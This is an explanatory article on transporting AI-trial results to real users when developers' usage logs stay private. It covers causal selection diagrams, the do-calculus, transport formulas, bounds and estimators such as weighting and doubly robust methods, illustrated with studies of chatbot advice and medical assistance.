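# Carrying AI trial results over to real users when the usage logs cannot be released

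## What does an evaluator want to know, and who holds the data?

Transporting an experimental result means using an experiment on one group of people to estimate an effect in a different group. The problem is familiar from medicine, where the patients who enrol in a drug trial often differ from those who later take the drug. Public institutes, non-profit organisations and universities now face it with AI models. They run experiments to find out how a model changes what people do, and they often want to know this about the model's real users, whose conversations are stored on the developer's servers.

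An outside evaluator has detailed data on its own trial participants but knows little about the model's real users. Its table has a row for each participant and task, recording who the person was, what the task was, whether the person was randomly given access to the model, and the outcome. The developer holds the *deployment logs*, its records of real conversations and sessions with the model, which can cover millions of people. But the logs have no control group, because everyone in them used the model, and they usually don't record outcomes. If a user asks about a painful knee, for example, the record ends when they close the window, and the developer doesn't find out whether the knee got better.

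*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In it, 2,302 UK residents each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular consumer models, under one of nine randomly assigned conditions. In eight of them the model gave advice on health, careers or relationships, with varying instructions; in the ninth it chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had improved no more than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. The institute had individual participants' records, including their randomly assigned conditions and their outcomes. OpenAI, the model's developer, had the records of people who took similar problems to GPT-4o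 on their own, some of them perhaps every night.

### What a trial estimates

A randomized controlled trial, or *trial*, randomly assigns people or tasks to work with or without an AI model, or with different versions of it. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the model, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person works either with the model or without it. But a trial can estimate the *average effect*, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect among the participants.

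Usage logs do not allow this comparison. People who choose to use a model may be more skilled or motivated than people who do not, so they might have done better even without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments of this kind, therefore treats logs as evidence only of association.

An average effect is relative to some alternative. Luettgau and colleagues compared advice with small talk from the same chatbot, so their result on well-being doesn't show whether either kind of conversation is better than having no chatbot. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and one similarly pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot, so a gain from Copilot is a gain over autocomplete. The effect of offering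 a model also differs from the effect of using it. If a third of the people with access ignore the model, their outcomes dilute the difference between the groups. The guidelines ask researchers to report both effects. The effect of use is the closer match for an evaluator who cares about current users, since everyone in the logs has used the model.

### From participants to users

A trial has *internal validity* if its estimate is right for the people who took part, and *external validity* if the result also holds for other people, tasks, settings or times. Degtiar and Rose (2021) point out in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* that an unbiased estimate for a target population needs both, although much of the statistical literature on cause and effect has focused on internal validity.

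The simplest way for external validity to fail is for participants and users to differ in an *effect modifier*, a characteristic, such as experience, that changes the size of the effect. Suppose a model saves beginners 30 minutes on a task and saves experts no time. If beginners make up 80 percent of the participants but only 20 percent of the users, the average saving is 24 minutes in the trial but 6 minutes among users.

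The trial in that example was run correctly. The error arises because the effect varies between people, and the characteristic it varies with is distributed differently among participants and users. If everyone had saved 24 minutes, the mix of people would not matter. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) states the same two conditions for medical trials and cites earlier work in which the resulting bias was potentially larger than the bias from flaws inside the study.

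With AI models, the most likely modifiers are skill in the subject and skill with AI, which the guidelines expect to be the strongest. These can have opposite effects. A beginner in programming may gain more from an assistant than an expert, who needs it less, but someone new to AI may gain almost nothing. One practitioner who spoke to Paskov and colleagues, an employee of an AI company, expected little benefit for a person who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. "Experience" on a recruitment form is therefore too vague to be useful unless the evaluator specifies whether it means experience in the subject or with AI.

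Statisticians often call it *generalizing* a result when the trial took place inside the target population, and *transporting* it when the participants came from elsewhere. An evaluator who recruits through a survey website, as the UK institute did, is normally transporting. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) describes the aim as estimating the effect in the target population without running a trial there, using the trial data and background facts about the target. Those facts are people's characteristics and sometimes also their outcomes without the treatment. A hospital may well know how untreated patients fare, but a developer's logs have no record of what users would have done without the model.

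### Three targets that are easy to confuse

Degtiar and Rose call the choice of a target population a critical decision. The *target population* here means the users, and their tasks, for whom the evaluator wants to estimate the effect. Two quite different groups can fit this definition.

One group an evaluator may want to know about is the model's current users, doing the tasks they now bring to it. A regulator who asks whether a chatbot is harming its customers, for example, wants to know its effect on this group. The usage logs cover these users, or at least those the developer sampled.

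The other group is everyone who might use the model. A ministry considering a chatbot for every school, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, needs to know the effect on people who have not started using it. Logs of current use are a poor guide to them, since early users probably chose the model because it suited their work. A representative sample of the public is a better guide, and the UK trial recruited one, so its results apply better to potential users than to GPT-4o's actual users. The institute also kept to a single structured session and, for ethical and safety reasons, did not study intensive use or use in a crisis, which raise the most serious public concerns. A null result on well-being from such a trial is weak evidence about the heaviest users.

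Another practitioner interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after several more years of practice. The later performance may be the relevant measure when deciding whether to release a model, but no current log includes users with those extra years of practice.

The rate at which the model behaves in some way often stands in for both effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a careful example. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week of December 2025, and estimates how often they show signs that the user is losing hold of their own beliefs, values or decisions. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the estimates imply that about 76,000, or roughly one in 1,300, have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This rate is useful to know, but it does not measure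 the chatbot's effect on people, which depends on how those users' beliefs would have developed without it. Some users might have found the same ideas on a web forum, and others might have dropped them after asking a friend.

A medical experiment shows how far a model's behaviour can diverge from its effect. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK participants written scenarios of illness and asked them to name the relevant conditions and decide where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, partly because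 people left out symptoms. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The groups did not differ measurably in their choice of where to seek help.

The middle figure is the one a developer could read from its logs. It looks respectable, but it doesn't show that people did worse with the model than without it. The models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may help people more, but showing that from a rate in conversations would still require a comparison group. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling the accuracy of a system's immediate output a first-order effect and what later happens to its users a second-order effect. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's answers, measure only first-order effects.

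### Why the logs stay inside

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use. The most obvious reason to keep the logs there is privacy, since people tell chatbots about bankruptcies and illnesses, and a record without a name can still identify someone. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes legal and privacy reviews before any release, reserves the company's right to check outside work for its confidential information, and lists exposure of a customer's unannounced product plans among the harms to prevent. Outsiders therefore have to rely on substitutes. Developers publish analyses of real use, such as Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people,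 but these often address the developer's own questions. Anyone can study public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, but these lean towards casual use. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic ran three outside groups' own questions on roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received *protected summaries*, in this case categories and the share of conversations in each, and never saw a conversation. None of these substitutes supplies the missing control group, so the causal part of any answer still has to come from a trial or from strong assumptions.

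### What a trial should state about its reach

The 2026 guidelines give external validity more attention than most published trials do. They recommend that researchers name, in each study, the population, task, organisational setting and AI system for which they expect the result to hold, and state where readers should not extend it.

"Users" or "workers" is too vague a description of the population. Researchers should define it by expertise in the subject and familiarity with AI, explain why they chose it, and report how closely their recruits match it, overall and in each arm of the trial. They should collect these characteristics before random assignment. They should also record the setting, including the place, supervision, timing and technical equipment, and specify the model just as carefully, because a result for one version or configuration may not hold for the next. The guidelines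 treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, and offer a template for stating its main claim that includes the population, setting, model, comparison and study period.

The British result would fit that template roughly as follows: among UK residents who chose one of three topics, a 20-minute advice session with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced no lasting difference in well-being after two to three weeks, compared with a session about hobbies. This summary omits the researchers' own filter, which checked every message and replaced potentially harmful advice before participants could see it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. Participants therefore used a slightly safer system than the public did, and anyone applying the result to the public version has to allow for that.

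Actual trials fall well short of the standard. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, mostly recruited by convenience. One team studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted four new frontier models released during a single trial of AI assistance in biology. It does not yet know whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

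By the guidelines' rule of thumb, detecting whether an effect differs between beginners and experts takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. A trial with 110 people is seldom large enough, and when it is not, the researchers cannot tell which characteristics they would need to match between participants and users.

The guidelines are new, and nobody has tested whether following them improves research. Regulation is slowly moving in a similar direction. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that institutions relying on an AI system's claims about people should have to show that those claims hold for the populations, circumstances, periods and workflows in which they use them. They note that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, already distinguishes external validity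 from the other kinds, but the guidance is voluntary.

For an outside evaluator, the hardest item on the list is the comparison between sample and target. The evaluator can describe its own participants in full detail, but the matching description of the users has to come from the developer. For applying a result to a new context, the guidelines call for either a fresh trial or a "transport analysis", but they don't explain how to do the analysis. Whether it is possible depends on how the two populations differ. Researchers mark these differences on causal graphs called selection diagrams.

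## When can a trial's effect be carried to another population?

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised selection diagrams to work out which differences between trial participants and other people matter for an effect, and what to do about them. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that earlier writing on the subject mainly listed "threats", or things that might go wrong. Few authors had stated the assumptions under which carrying a result over would be right, and Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to make such assumptions in private.

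### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, a rule that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background influences outside the graph. The rule can take any form, since the graph shows only which variables enter it. Leaving out an arrow from age to recovery, for example, means assuming that age makes no difference to recovery once the other causes of recovery are held fixed. A dashed arc between two variables marks a hidden common cause.

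In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone were given x. On the graph, do(x) deletes every arrow into the treatment, because its usual causes no longer determine who gets it, and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Random assignment makes the same change in the real world, so a trial estimates P(y | do(x)). This is the distribution of Y(1) when x means working with the model and of Y(0) when x means working without it.

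The two probabilities can rank the same treatments in opposite orders. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic whose doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and a second treatment to everyone else. With one choice of their numbers, 40 percent of all patients would recover on the first treatment and 30 percent on the second. But the oldest patients never recover, so the clinic's records show a recovery rate of zero for the first treatment and 37.5 percent for the second. A doctor who relied on the records would choose the second treatment, even though the first works better across all patients.

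Researchers trace the paths between two variables on the graph to find out whether one carries information about the other. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it or branches out from it, unless the variable is a *collider*, where two arrows on the path meet. A collider blocks the path until it is held fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if we know that at least one coin landed tails, seeing heads on the first means the second must be tails. Two sets of variables are *d-separated* if every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given the variables held fixed.

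### Selection nodes

Pearl and Bareinboim start from two populations that share a causal graph. Wherever a variable's mechanism or the background influences on it might differ between the two, they add a square node S with an arrow into that variable. This *selection node* indicates whether the graph describes the trial participants or the target population, and isn't a characteristic of any person.

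A researcher who leaves the selection node off a variable assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations. Only these shared mechanisms allow anything learned in one population to be used in the other. If every variable has a node, the trial contributes nothing, and the effect has to be estimated from scratch in the target population. As Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variable selection for transportability*, leaving a node out is a stronger assumption than including it, so a researcher in doubt should add it. The temptation is to leave it out, because each extra node makes a usable answer less likely.

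Park and Lee warn that two populations can have the same distribution of a variable without sharing its mechanism, so matching statistics do not prove that a node can be removed. For example, trial participants and ordinary users might check a model's answers equally often, the participants because a supervisor is watching and the users because their own money is at stake. The rates would no longer match if the supervisor left.

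### Three cases and their formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's three standard cases are about applying the result of a trial in Los Angeles to New York. In each, P stands for probabilities in the trial population and P∗ for those in the target population.

In the first case New Yorkers are older, and age affects how people respond to the treatment. The only selection node points at age, z. People of the same age then respond alike in both cities, and the transport formula, which expresses the target effect in terms of trial data and target data, is

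P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

The result for each age group comes from the trial, and the share of people in each group comes from New York. In the earlier example of beginners and experts, the same reweighting turned the trial average of 24 minutes saved into 6 minutes among users. Demographers have reweighted this way for a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim showed when it is correct.

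The second case looks the same in a spreadsheet. Nobody has recorded age, but both cities have data on language proficiency, which goes with age and has no effect of its own on treatment or outcome. New Yorkers score higher. If they simply learn languages younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the selection node points at proficiency and the right formula has no reweighting in it at all:

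P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

An invented example shows how reweighting can go wrong. Suppose a treatment adds 10 points for young people and 30 for old people, and Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, so a trial there finds an average effect of 20. In Los Angeles, 20 percent of the young and 80 percent of the old are proficient at languages. Proficient people there are mostly old and gain 26 points on average, while the rest gain 14. In New York, 68 percent of people are proficient, so reweighting the Los Angeles results by proficiency gives 22.2 points. But if New York has the same age mix and more of its young people are proficient, the true effect is still 20. If instead age and proficiency are linked as in Los Angeles, and 80 percent of New Yorkers are old, the true effect is 26. Data on treatment, outcome and proficiency cannot distinguish these two cases, so the researcher has to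 know why the populations differ.

The third case concerns a variable that lies between treatment and outcome, such as a biological marker that the drug changes and that in turn affects the disease. Suppose the marker responds to the drug differently in New York. Its distribution then has to come from the target, among people who take the treatment:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | x)

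This formula resembles the first, but its weights are P∗(z | x) instead of P∗(z) because the treatment affects z. It also needs the further assumption that no hidden variable affects both treatment and marker in the target population. Otherwise, the marker's values among people who take the drug would be misleading about how it responds to the drug. In addition, no hidden variable can affect both marker and outcome. The marker is a collider between its selection node and any such variable, so conditioning on the marker would open a path from the selection node to the outcome.

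### The general condition

A set of variables T is *s-admissible* if, once T and the assigned treatment are known, learning which population a person belongs to reveals nothing more about their outcome. In symbols,

(Y ⊥ S | T, X) in the selection diagram with all arrows into X removed,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Age is s-admissible in the first case. In the second the empty set is enough. If researchers can measure an s-admissible set of characteristics that were in place before treatment, the first formula is valid with those characteristics as z. When the set includes something the treatment affects, they also need its distribution under treatment in the target, as in the third case.

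The second requirement for using the formula is *overlap*. As Mehrotra and colleagues state it, every combination of the chosen characteristics that occurs in the target population must have some chance of appearing in each arm of the trial. If a trial enrolled only students, reweighting its results cannot give the effect on retired people unless the researcher is willing to extrapolate.

A selection node that points only at the treatment doesn't prevent a trial's effect from being carried over, because random assignment already keeps people's inclinations from affecting what they receive. New Yorkers may be more willing than Angelenos to take a drug, but that doesn't change what the drug would do if everybody took it.

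### What the do-calculus adds

Inspecting the graph becomes unreliable when it has four or five variables and several selection nodes. A researcher can then use the *do-calculus*, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting probabilities that contain do(). Each rule applies only when the graph shows a particular d-separation. Rule 1 lets the researcher add or drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome. Rule 2 lets them replace the action do(z) with the observation z when only z's own effect links it to the outcome. Rule 3 lets them add or drop an action that cannot affect the outcome.

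In its original use the aim was to eliminate do() altogether, so that an effect could be computed from observational data. For transport the aim is to separate do() from S. A term with do() and no S can be estimated in the trial. A term with S and no do() can be estimated by observing the target. The third formula above takes three lines:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P∗(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | do(x))

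= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | x)

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second uses Rule 1, because z blocks the only path from the selection node to the outcome. The third uses Rule 2, because no hidden variable connects the treatment and the marker.

A finished derivation also shows which variables need to be measured. For a larger diagram with two selection nodes, Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula that omits two of the variables, so nobody has to measure those two in either population.

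Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, gave an algorithm for finding a derivation and proved it *complete*, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists for a given diagram. If the algorithm fails, no formula exists. An evaluator can therefore learn before collecting any data whether the planned measurements could be enough to calculate the effect in the other population.

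The guarantee depends on the diagram, which may be wrong. It is also a worst-case guarantee, because the algorithm assumes nothing about the form of the mechanisms and treats every variable as a possible effect modifier. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a researcher willing to assume, for instance, that two causes do not interact can sometimes transport an effect that the algorithm classifies as not transportable.

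In the smallest diagram with no formula for carrying the effect over, a treatment affects an outcome, a hidden trait affects both, and a selection node points at the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove the impossibility by describing two worlds that nobody could tell apart. In both, half the people have the hidden trait, and exactly those people take the treatment when left to themselves. In the trial population of both worlds, a person succeeds when they have either the trait or the treatment but not both. In the first world's target population, people succeed when they have both or neither, and in the second world's target population, everyone succeeds.

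In both worlds, an observer of the target population sees only people whose treatment agrees with their trait, and all of them succeed. The trial results are also identical. But if everyone in the target population received the treatment, half would succeed in the first world and all of them in the second. So no calculation from the trial results and the observations can determine what share would succeed.

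A researcher with this diagram can argue that the outcome's mechanism is the same in both populations, and delete the node. Alternatively, the researcher can measure the trait and the outcomes in the target population and estimate the effect there, provided that some people take the treatment and some don't, both among those with the trait and among those without it.

### Data fusion

Each factor in a transport formula can come from a different source, so researchers can use more than one trial and more than one target. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, use the term *data fusion* for combining datasets that differ in population, in sampling, and in whether anyone intervened. Researchers usually combine studies by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of their results. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, objected that this means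 "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". In his view, a study on a very different population should be left out of the average, but it may still make the estimate of one factor it shares with the target more precise.

Park and Lee work through an example in which neither source would be enough. They want the effect of setting A on an outcome Y in a target population, where two further variables, B and C, play a part. The first source is purely observational and differs from the target in how A comes about. The second is an experiment in which researchers set both A and C, in a population where C normally comes about differently. The two combine as

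P∗(y | do(a)) = Σ_{b,c} P¹(c | a, b) · P²(b, y | do(a, c))

The first source shows how C depends on A and B. It is unusual only in A, which doesn't matter because this factor takes the value of A as given. The second source provides the outcome. It is unusual in C, which doesn't matter because the experimenters set C themselves. Park and Lee compare the formula to a jigsaw puzzle with pieces from several boxes.

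The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright urged researchers to combine trials with other kinds of evidence. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replied that they had overlooked a formal theory of how to do it. The review *Data integration in causal inference* describes a narrower class of problems, in which no single sample contains all the relevant variables, as more challenging. An outside evaluator of an AI model has a problem of this kind. The evaluator's trial records traits and outcomes, the deployment logs record tasks and working habits, and no one can link a person in the trial to a person in the logs.

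### A diagram for an AI assistant

In a trial where some people do their tasks with an AI assistant and others without it, the treatment is access to the assistant. The other nodes in the causal diagram are the user's traits, the task, the model's version and settings, the way the person works with the model, and the outcome. Traits affect the way of working, the outcome, and also the task, because people bring the work they have. The task and the model version each affect the way of working and the outcome, and the way of working affects the outcome. Among real users, there is one more arrow, from traits to access, because nobody assigned them the assistant.

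A cautious evaluator starts by putting a selection node on each of these variables, then looks for data or arguments to address each node.

Traits and tasks belong to the first of the three cases. An evaluator that knows the joint distribution of experience and tasks among users can reweight the trial to match it. Separate distributions are not enough, because they don't show how often beginners and experts each bring hard tasks. A developer can usually identify the task from the conversation, but may have to ask users about their experience or infer it from what they write.

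The model version is part of the treatment, so people who used different versions received different treatments. Bareinboim and Pearl note that treatments with several versions, such as "exercise at least 15 minutes a day", fit the same framework. A developer knows exactly which versions its customers used. If the trial included those versions, their shares can serve as weights. If it did not, overlap fails, and the evaluator must either assume that the new version works like the old one or run another trial. Such gaps will be common, since four frontier models appeared during one biology trial. Differences in settings cause the same problem. For example, the UK institute's message filter was part of the treatment for its participants but not for the public.

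How people work with the model is a variable of the third kind. Suppose 80 percent of trial participants check the model's answers, and 90 percent of those who check get the task right, compared with 60 percent of those who don't. The overall success rate is 84 percent. If only 30 percent of real users check, the formula gives 69 percent. If people without the model succeed 70 percent of the time, the model raises success by 14 points in the trial but lowers it by one point among real users. These numbers are invented, but supervision in a trial could easily produce such a gap in how often people check.

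With selection nodes left only on traits t, tasks k and way of working w, the success rate with the model among users is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_{t,k,w} P(y | do(x), t, k, w) · P∗(w | x, t, k) · P∗(t, k)

The logs could in principle supply P∗(w | x, t, k), at least for habits visible in a conversation, such as asking follow-up questions and making corrections. They don't show whether a user checked an answer in a textbook. The formula also fails if careful people check more and would do better even without checking, unless carefulness is one of the traits the evaluator measured. People in the control arm work without the model, so they have no w, and their results are weighted only by traits and tasks.

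The logs cannot remove the selection node on the outcome, which represents everything that makes the same person, doing the same task in the same way, fare differently outside the trial. A colleague may catch the mistake before it does damage, or a deadline may force a hasty decision. The effect also depends on what people would do without the model, since asking a friend who is a nurse is better than using a search engine. To check these differences, the evaluator would need outcomes for users and for comparable people without the model, and the logs contain neither. A follow-up survey could supply the users' outcomes, but the evaluator has to rely on the trial's design for the outcomes without the model. Bean and colleagues let their control group use whatever they would normally use at home, which makes it more plausible that the control outcomes resemble those in real life.

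Hidden traits are almost as hard to deal with when an evaluator is interested in current users, because choosing the assistant is what defines that group. If motivation affects both the choice and the outcome, users differ from participants in motivation, and weighting for experience and task does not remove that difference. A selection node on access would be harmless if the evaluator instead wanted to know the assistant's effect on everyone in a population.

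### Do the graphs matter, and is the effect constant on any scale?

Many statisticians work with potential outcomes and draw no graphs. Their condition for transport is that, among people with the same characteristics, average Y(1) is the same in the trial and the target, and so is average Y(0). *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) shows that a slightly stronger condition, which requires whole distributions to match and not just averages, is equivalent to s-admissibility when all the characteristics were in place before treatment. In that case, the two schools run much the same analysis. The graphs can also handle variables that the treatment affects, but Huitfeldt and colleagues knew of no published case in which a researcher had argued convincingly that transporting an effect required such a variable.

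That extension is hard to do without for an AI assistant, because the way people work with the model comes after treatment and probably differs between populations. The graphs also make assumptions easier to criticize. It is difficult to judge whether average Y(0) is the same given experience, but a critic can point to a drawn arrow from motivation to outcome. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures*, call conditions of this kind strong and untestable, and drawing a graph does not change that.

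A third camp prefers multilevel models, which estimate an effect for each group and pull the estimates partway towards one another. The blog post *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012) records an exchange with Bareinboim in which the blogger found nothing wrong with the graphical treatment but thought such problems were easier to understand in multilevel terms. Pearl and Bareinboim object that the multilevel tradition rarely separates experimental from observational data. When there is only one trial and the logs contain no outcomes, that separation is essential, and there are few groups to pool.

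The more consequential dispute is about how much has to stay constant. S-admissibility requires outcomes with treatment and outcomes without it each to match across populations, so researchers must account for every cause of the outcome that differs. Huitfeldt and colleagues think this is often unrealistic. In their example, a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Some unmeasured cause of heart disease surely differs between the trial and another country, so a researcher who requires s-admissibility can make no prediction there. Most doctors would still predict no effect, because they assume that the *effect* is constant, which is a weaker assumption and involves fewer characteristics.

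It is hard to know whether a trial's effect stays constant across populations as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose a model cuts serious errors from 20 to 10 percent of tasks in a trial, and a survey finds that its real users make serious errors in 20 percent of their tasks. If the model halves errors everywhere, those users would have made them in 40 percent of tasks without it, so the estimated benefit is 20 percentage points. If it removes 10 percentage points everywhere, they would have made them in 30 percent, so the estimated benefit is 10 points. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the ratio and the difference cannot both be constant across populations unless the treatment has no effect on average or the stronger conditions hold. Many clinical researchers expect the ratio to vary less than the difference.

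Huitfeldt and colleagues give a reason to expect a constant ratio. If a treatment only ever prevents a bad outcome, and the factors that decide whether it works for a person are equally common in both populations, the ratio of risks stays the same. If the treatment only ever causes the bad outcome, the ratio of the chances of avoiding that outcome stays the same instead. The argument weakens when a treatment does both. AI assistants correct some mistakes and introduce others, so the argument gives an evaluator little reason to expect a constant ratio.

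The choice of scale also changes which characteristics matter. In a toy example from Mehrotra and colleagues, a programme against cognitive decline has been tested in Finland, and the aim is to estimate its effect in the United States. Blood pressure and a gene both affect the risk of decline, and both differ between the countries. Transporting the risk difference requires data on blood pressure only, while transporting the risk ratio, or the risk in either arm, also requires data on the gene. Mehrotra and colleagues could tell this only because they had written the example's equations themselves.

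It is safer for an evaluator to adjust for as many causes of the outcome as possible and to report whether the conclusion changes with the scale. In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, adding causes of the outcome made transported estimates more precise, while adding characteristics that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome made them less precise. An evaluator who can ask a developer for only a few variables should therefore start with those that affect success at the task, even if participants and users differ more noticeably in other ways.

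### When the answer is an interval

Completeness results establish which effects researchers can compute exactly from a diagram. Recent work studies how to bound the others. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect *partially transportable* if the available data limit a probability to an interval that is narrower than 0 to 1 and holds in every model that fits the diagram. Park and Lee's 2026 paper revises that work and corrects the conditions for one of its main bounds. Their algorithm splits the target quantity into factors, computes each factor exactly from some source where possible, bounds the rest, and multiplies them all together. They prove that the resulting intervals are always valid, though not always as narrow as the data would allow.

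Sometimes the range of possible answers cannot be narrowed. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies a related problem, predicting an outcome in a new population when there are hidden causes. In its two-variable example, exact transport fails, but there is an interval in which every value is the true answer for some pair of models that fits the diagram.

Park and Lee start from a simple bound. Suppose 60 percent of a population choose to use a model, and 45 percent of the population both use it and succeed. If everybody used it, at least 45 percent would succeed, because nothing would change for the people who already use it. The 40 percent who don't use it now might all fail or all succeed, so the success rate would lie between 45 and 85 percent.

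When everyone in the population uses the model, the same reasoning gives an interval of 0 to 100 percent for their success without it, because there are no non-users to observe. A narrower interval requires data from the trial's control arm and an argument that the omitted selection nodes were correctly left out. Park and Lee also treat the probabilities from each source as exact, whereas an evaluator has to estimate every factor in the formula from a few hundred participants and a table of altered shares.

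## How is the effect estimated from a trial and a table of summaries?

The effect is easiest to estimate when users and tasks fall into a few groups. In an invented example, a trial gives 1,000 programmers one task each, and a random half of them work with a coding assistant. The assistant helps novices most and makes experts worse at unfamiliar tasks. Novices do 20 percent of the tasks in the trial but 60 percent of those in deployment.

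| Programmer and task | Effect on success rate (points) | Share of trial | Share of deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, routine | +20 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Novice, unfamiliar | +10 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Expert, routine | +10 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Expert, unfamiliar | −10 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |

Multiplying each group's effect by its share and adding the results gives an average effect of +3 points in the trial and +11 points in deployment. This calculation is the transport formula for traits and tasks, and it is valid if the effect within each group is the same in both populations. With a dozen characteristics, though, many combinations would have one participant or none, so evaluators need statistical models to estimate the effects for those combinations.

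### With a row for every user

In the standard case, the evaluator has the characteristics z of each of N people sampled from the target population, but not their outcomes. One approach is *outcome modelling*. The evaluator fits a regression in each arm of the trial, which predicts the outcome from z. Call the predictions g₁(z) for people with the AI model and g₀(z) for people without it. The evaluator then makes both predictions for everyone in the target sample and averages the differences:

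effect = (1/N) Σ_j [g₁(z_j) − g₀(z_j)], with j running over the target sample

Goldstein, Phelan and colleagues (2018), in *An Outcome Model Approach to Translating a Randomized Controlled Trial Results*, fitted a machine-learning model to each arm of a trial of two drugs in 9,306 people at risk of diabetes, then applied the models to 20,068 patients of Duke University's health system. One drug, valsartan, lowered the five-year risk of diabetes by 5.6 percentage points in the trial, and the estimated reduction for Duke's patients was 6.9 points. Researchers can fit such models before they know the target population, then apply them to any population, however small. But they need the same characteristics in both datasets, and Duke's records contained only 35 of the trial's 46.

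The other approach is *weighting*. Each participant counts in proportion to the density ratio

w(z) = P∗(z) / P(z),

which is how common people with characteristics z are in the target relative to the trial. These are the weights in the table. A novice on a routine task counts five times, because such tasks are five times as common in deployment. The estimated effect is the difference between the weighted average outcomes in the two arms:

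effect = Σ_{i with} w(z_i) y_i / Σ_{i with} w(z_i) − Σ_{i without} w(z_i) y_i / Σ_{i without} w(z_i)

When there are too many characteristics to count each combination, the evaluator can combine the trial and target rows and fit a logistic regression for the probability p(z) that a row comes from the trial. The density ratio is then proportional to (1 − p(z)) / p(z). *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks, deriving a score that weights each test question by how much more common its type is in deployment than in the benchmark.

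Outcome modelling is wrong if the regressions are wrong, and weighting is wrong if the weights are. A *doubly robust* estimator combines them, and is right in large samples if either part is. For each arm a, it estimates the average outcome in the target as

(1/N) Σ_j g_a(z_j) + Σ_i w(z_i) [y_i − g_a(z_i)] / Σ_i w(z_i), with i running over arm a

This estimate starts from the regression's average prediction for the target and adds the weighted average of its errors in the trial. If the regression is right, those errors average out to zero under any weights that depend only on z. When the regression is wrong but the weights are right, the weighted average error estimates how far off the regression is in the target, so adding it corrects the prediction.

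The approaches differ greatly in precision. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) compared them on simulated data in which every model had the correct form. With about 1,000 trial participants in a cohort of 10,000, and strong selection into the trial, the variance of the estimated effect was 0.015 for outcome modelling, 0.04 for a doubly robust estimator and 0.43 for weighting. Weighting was also less precise in Goldstein and colleagues' study, with about twice the standard error of outcome modelling.

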